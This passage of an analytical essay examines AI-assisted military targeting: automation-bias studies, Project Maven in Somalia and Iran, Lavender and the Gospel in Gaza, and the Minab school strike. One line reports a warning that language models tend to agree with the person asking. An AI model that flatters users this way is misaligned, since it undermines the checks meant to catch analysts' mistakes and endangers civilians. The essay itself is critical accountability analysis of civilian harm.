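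Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% of the time when it was not, while the public made no such distinction. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, but it is more worrying than they suggest, because the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one in the experiment. The cadets were responding only to a description, and an officer in a war may have no other way to judge an adviser.

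Better software may also make people check less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. As a hypothetical example, if a system is wrong 10% of the time and its users catch 60% of the errors, errors get through in 4% of cases. If a better system is wrong 5% of the time but its users check less and catch 20% of the errors, errors still get through in 4% of cases. Kahn and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the best protection is to require users to verify the advice independently, and that hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust.

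Neither experiment tested language models, which can produce fluent reasons for a wrong answer. Manson warns that these models' answers tend to agree with the person asking. That would be a serious flaw in a tool for checking targets, which is meant to catch analysts' mistakes.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

The experiments used friendly and hostile aircraft but no civilian ones, and none of the aircraft were disguised. In a war, an enemy learns what the software looks for and avoids it, or imitates something harmless. Lewis and Ilachinski accept that an armed group could paint a red cross on an arms store, so their tool would only alert a human operator.

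The participants had little time for each picture but judged only ten, and the cadets earned a tiny amount of course credit for taking part. In a targeting centre, the number of decisions adds to the pressure. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that language models had raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, and that the ability to cross-check them was eroding. If analysts spent ten minutes on each of 5,000 targets, they would need 833 hours, or 104 eight-hour shifts, every day. In September, witnesses similarly told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026).

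The experiment also could not test what people overlook when a machine raises no alarm, because participants always gave their own answer before they heard any advice. With a warning tool, this is the most worrying kind of automation bias.

The main difference is that the researchers knew the right answer for every aircraft. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story made with the AI Now Institute, describes an imagined case in which nobody does. A phone enters a building that an army is watching and sends a text, which software translates as including the words "launching soon". Other software links the phone to a 30-year-old man and rates his likelihood of belonging to the enemy army at seven out of ten, just enough for him to count as a member. The evidence includes his online contacts, six phone calls and his trips past a base. An analyst who cannot read the original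 language has three minutes to review the evidence, skips some of it and confirms the score.

Airwars invented the case to explain the technology, so it can't show how often such errors happen, but it describes a real problem with testing. To measure how often a system wrongly flags civilians, testers need a list of people whose status they know for certain. An army's list of known fighters comes from its own earlier intelligence. If that intelligence wrongly treats men who phone fighters as fighters, software that makes the same mistake will score well in the test. Units rarely learn after a strike that they misidentified someone, so the list seldom gets corrected. An army may therefore be unable to measure the error rate that the example sets at 1%, on which the rest of the example depends.

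Warning tools are easier to test, because anyone who replays the video slowly can see a child crossing a yard. The US military could run the software on its archived strike footage, including strikes that it later accepted had killed civilians, and count how many people the software spotted in time and how often it raised a false alarm. Lewis and Ilachinski point out that militaries don't use the results of real strikes even to correct the models behind their collateral damage estimates.

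## AI targeting in Somalia, Gaza and Iran

Nobody has published a test of warning software on archived strike footage, but militaries have used AI to find targets for nine years. Reporters have pieced together what happened in Somalia from late 2017, in Gaza from October 2023 and in Iran in 2026. In all three places, people approved the strikes. The militaries also changed their rules or the pace of bombing at about the time they introduced the software, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm came from the AI.

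### Project Maven in the field

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes how Project Maven grew from software for spotting objects in drone video into a two-part system. Algorithms detect possible targets in images and video. A single display, the Maven Smart System, then combines those detections with radar, satellite images and text so that staff can act on them faster. Google worked on the project at first but left in 2018 after protests, and Palantir, a US data-analysis company, replaced it.

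A Google spokesperson said at the time that flagging images for review was meant to save lives. Katrina Manson wrote the book that is the main source for Maven's early history. In an interview reposted by techyes.pages.dev, she says that many military users wanted to save American lives and reduce civilian harm, but that the programme very quickly turned to selecting targets.

One attack known in detail took place in October 2019, when US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. While most US surveillance was trained on the compound, Maven's software detected a vehicle about 300 m away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to a survivor named Barakat, the men in the vehicle were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. He lost an arm, and his two friends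 died.

The software detected a vehicle that people had overlooked, which is what its advocates hope it will do. But people, not the software, decided that the vehicle was a threat, and they had little time to find out who was in it. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

Use of the system has grown since then. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, had used Maven's algorithms to help find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. By September 2026, more than 100,000 personnel were using the Maven Smart System (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

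### Somalia before and after Maven

In December 2017 Maven reached Baledogle, an air base in Somalia where US special forces were stationed. The United States had been attacking al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group, for over a decade. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, compares Airwars' records for the two years before that month with those for the two years after.

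| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before | Two years after | After divided by before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 |

Most of the additional deaths came from additional strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths came from the higher rate.

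Shabibi doesn't claim that Maven caused the rise, and names other changes that could have. In March 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which lifted the near-certainty standard there. Officers further down the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. In The Nation's *Death From Above*, a senior Somali security official said there was not enough intelligence to justify air strikes.

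The looser rules alone could explain the whole pattern. They came about nine months before Maven, so the "before" period includes some strikes under the new rules. The rules and the software may also have had opposite effects. If looser rules had raised civilian deaths per strike by 65% and Maven had cut them by 20%, the rate would have risen by 32%, the increase found in the records. Shabibi is right that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, but this comparison could not have detected a moderate reduction.

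The rise in the rate is also less certain than the rise in strikes. The rate rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31). With numbers this small, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in four.

New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several forces bomb Somalia and that Airwars' broad inclusion criteria could lead it to count other countries' strikes as American. The two minimums in the table add up to 104 deaths in four years, whereas Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 for the whole campaign since 2007, counting only incidents with fair or better evidence. The comparison therefore probably includes some weaker allegations. That matters less if their share stayed the same over the four years, but nobody has checked whether it did.

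Nobody can calculate a civilian-to-combatant ratio for either period, because there is no reliable count of the fighters killed. If each strike after 2017 also killed about a third more fighters, the ratio did not change. US Africa Command, which runs operations in Somalia, announces fighter deaths, but its figures are unreliable. It said that a strike near El Buur on 1 April 2018 killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. The Intercept (2019) reported that the command admitted a year later that a woman and a child were among the five. This correction raises the strike's ratio from 0 to 0.67.

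Such corrections were rare. In the first half of 2019 the command tracked seven reports of attacks that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians, according to internal documents obtained by The Intercept (2020), but acknowledged no civilian casualties for that year.

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is "critical" for deterring wars and for protecting civilians when wars happen, and that the US military can now fight more responsibly and precisely. Neither statement addresses the Somali figures. The better defence of the software is that Manson's worst accuracy figures may not apply in Somalia. She reports that the first models detected objects correctly less than 30% of the time in new terrain, and sometimes less than 10%. But engineers had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia, so Somali terrain should have been the most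 familiar.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

More is known about how officers used AI in Gaza, because some of them talked to reporters. In November 2023, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into the Gospel, which recommends buildings to bomb. In April 2024, they published his investigation into Lavender, which marks people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

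The Gospel mainly increased the number of targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the software produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. The army said it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or about 430 a day. In 2021 it had struck about 1,500 in 11 days, or 136 a day. Not all of the 15,000 targets came from the Gospel, but the army could hardly have kept up that pace with the older method.

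Lavender used information about known fighters to find people with similar contacts, phone habits and other features, and gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Six intelligence officers told Abraham that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected fighters. The number changed with the cut-off score that commanders chose.

About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of the names Lavender had flagged by hand and found that about 90% were right. After that, the officers said, the army let them act on the list without examining the evidence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. At that speed, one person could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, compared with more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each.

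If the sample was typical, about 3,700 of the people on the list did not belong to either armed wing. The officers said the software sometimes misidentified people as fighters, including police and civil defence workers, fighters' relatives, people with the same name as a fighter, and people using a phone that a fighter had once owned. The true error rate may be higher than 10%, because the staff who checked the sample relied on the army's own idea of who was an operative. One source said the software's training data had included employees of the Hamas-run interior security ministry.

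Even so, wrongly marked people may have been the smaller part of the harm. The officers said the army preferred to strike junior operatives at home, where another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted staff when a marked man arrived. The army often used unguided bombs to save the guided ones for more important targets. The next table uses invented numbers for 100 strikes on homes, each of which kills the marked man and some of the civilians around him.

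| Invented case, 100 strikes | Fighters killed | Civilians killed | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 wrong targets, five bystanders per strike | 90 | 510 | 5.7 |
| No wrong targets, five bystanders per strike | 100 | 500 | 5.0 |
| 10 wrong targets, one bystander per strike | 90 | 110 | 1.2 |

Perfect identification would lower the civilian casualty ratio only from 5.7 to 5.0, while sparing four of the five bystanders would lower it to 1.2 even with the same identification errors. So the army's limits on expected civilian deaths, which it had raised to as many as 20 for a junior operative, probably mattered more than Lavender's error rate.

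The Israeli military rejected much of this account. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

The denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. In it, the head of an AI centre in Israeli military intelligence described software that starts with known members of a group and finds others like them. The claims about 20-second checks are harder to test because they come from a handful of anonymous officers, whose units may not have been typical, and the army has released no records of how long reviews took.

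Commanders set the policy of attacking junior members at home. In earlier wars the army had reserved such strikes for senior figures, and officers built the case against each one by hand. After 7 October 2023 it decided to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target, regardless of rank. The Lavender software made that practical, since no staff could have compiled tens of thousands of names by hand in a few weeks. It is therefore fair to blame Lavender in part for the number of strikes on homes, but nobody outside the army can say which deaths followed from its recommendations.

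### Maven in Iran

The Iran campaign is the largest known use of AI in targeting by the United States. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Central Command also used Claude, Anthropic's large language model, through Maven to generate and prioritise targets, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026).

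O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. The one-month total is about the same as the 12,896 strikes that the US-led coalition carried out against Islamic State in nearly two years, though one of those strikes could cover several targets. "With Maven's help" could mean that the software proposed the target, ranked it, suggested a weapon or just displayed the target on a map.

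US doctrine still requires a commander to decide whether to strike. Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely worked as programmed but that the people behind it might be unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, said armies were using these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

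### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. Most of what investigators and reporters have learned since then concerns an old database.

The school stands less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and was once inside its perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images that dates the wall separating them to between 2013 and 2016. By 2018 the school's walls were pink and blue, and it had a website.

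The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that a US intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official database the US military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years late. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office had already pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the system.

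When the war came, the Defense Intelligence Agency's entry still listed the school as part of the base. Officers at Central Command reportedly used that entry to produce strike coordinates without comparing it with current images, according to Just Security. They may also have been warned, since three sources told CNN that the software used to develop targets had repeatedly alerted users to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored the alerts for the sake of "expediency", as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* recounts.

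Target vetting, in which analysts confirm that the intelligence behind a target is accurate, is a further, optional check. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is still unclear whether Central Command asked for vetting.

The UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September 2026 that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States carried out the attack. It concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and that the attack was a war crime because US forces had acted recklessly. The missiles' guidance had worked, so more accurate missiles would not have spared the children. Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths in London, found that US forces had time to notice their mistake before they struck the area again.

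The US government has not publicly accepted these findings. By 11 March, a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, according to The New York Times (2026). President Trump said in late June that he had not read the Pentagon's report and did not think it was "us", according to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In July a group of senators demanded that the Pentagon release its findings on the school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026), but the Pentagon had not done so by late September.

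### Old data or an AI error?

The wrong entry was years older than Maven's role in the war, so AI did not create it. Nobody has reported that software mistook a picture of the school for a naval building. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former officials and others familiar with the operation blamed people rather than AI. According to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026), they said human intelligence failures had led analysts to overlook clear signs that the building was a school.

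Later reporting complicates that verdict. In a Bloomberg investigation in September, officials involved in the unreleased internal review described a series of preventable failures. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), these included flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. The post's title overstates its text, which doesn't single out AI as the cause. The officials also said that Trump's demand for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to compile targets.

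These accounts are consistent if the software passed on a false entry and the staff trusted the result. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI amplifies existing failures. A language model that ranks database entries cannot detect a false one unless someone connects it to better information, and the analyst's 2019 note was in a tool that was not connected to the model.

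It is harder to say whether the school would have survived without AI. Planners working by hand would have known of a naval base at Minab and used the same database. But they would have had to choose fewer targets for the first day, so either the school would have been less likely to make the list or someone would have had more time to look at it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs. That shortage began before Maven and would have made checking difficult even at a slower pace.

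Minab is also a good case for a different kind of AI, software that checks each target against recent satellite images and public maps. It might well have flagged a building with a playground and a website. After the strike, Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. The CNN report gives a reason for caution, because if staff in a hurry ignored the alerts they already had, they may ignore new ones.

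### More targets and no error rate

The field records contain plenty of evidence that AI helps armies find and strike more targets, but much less that it reduces mistakes per target. Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* cites unnamed officials who considered targeting in the Iran campaign an improvement overall, even counting Minab. The Pentagon has published no error rates to support this.

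A rough check with outside figures is inconclusive. HRANA had recorded about 1,600 civilian deaths in Iran by 31 March, or about 0.12 for each of the 13,000 targets, while the 2025 US campaign in Yemen killed up to 0.22 civilians per strike. If the deadliest strike in Iran and the two deadliest in Yemen are left out, Iran has the higher rate, at about 0.11 against 0.08. Many Iranian targets were fixed bases, some of them probably empty, and HRANA's count is a minimum. Central Command also had Maven during both campaigns, so comparing them could not isolate the effect of AI even if the counts were perfect.

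Suppose an army strikes 100 targets a day and 3% of them are wrong. If software cuts the error rate to 1% but the army now strikes 1,000 targets a day, the number of wrong targets rises from three a day to ten. Semafor also warns that automation could make deadly errors at scale. Schmitt's point that an efficient campaign may end sooner could apply to AI targeting, but the bombing of Iran did not end the war quickly, since US strikes resumed after the April ceasefire.

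A proper test would need a record of every target, including those that staff rejected. Each record would show whether software proposed, ranked or checked the target, how old the intelligence was, who approved the strike and how long they spent on it. The test would also need the expected number of civilian deaths and a count of the civilians and fighters killed, with site visits for at least a random sample. Researchers could then compare targets proposed by software with those proposed by analysts, for the same kinds of building in the same weeks. Because Maven reached units at different times, they could also check whether errors changed when it arrived, using units without it as the comparison.

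The military already holds much of this information. In 2025 Africa Command provided death tolls for each of its declared strikes in Somalia, about 76 fighters in 14 strikes by early April, according to New America's *AFRICOM Provides Death Tolls for 2025 Strikes*. The command found no civilian deaths in any of them, so the test would need outside checks. The number of strikes that Maven's algorithms assisted is still classified, and the Pentagon has scrapped the civilian harm database that could have been used for the comparison. The UN talks on autonomous weapons would not force the release of such records either, because, as Shabibi reports, their definition covers only systems that both select and strike a target, which excludes Maven.

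After Minab, Central Command began using AI to re-verify its intelligence. It could probably soon publish how many entries on its target list were out of date, how many of those the software caught, and how many of the outdated ones US forces had already struck. These may be the most useful figures, because they would give outsiders a first estimate of how often the targets in Iran were wrong.
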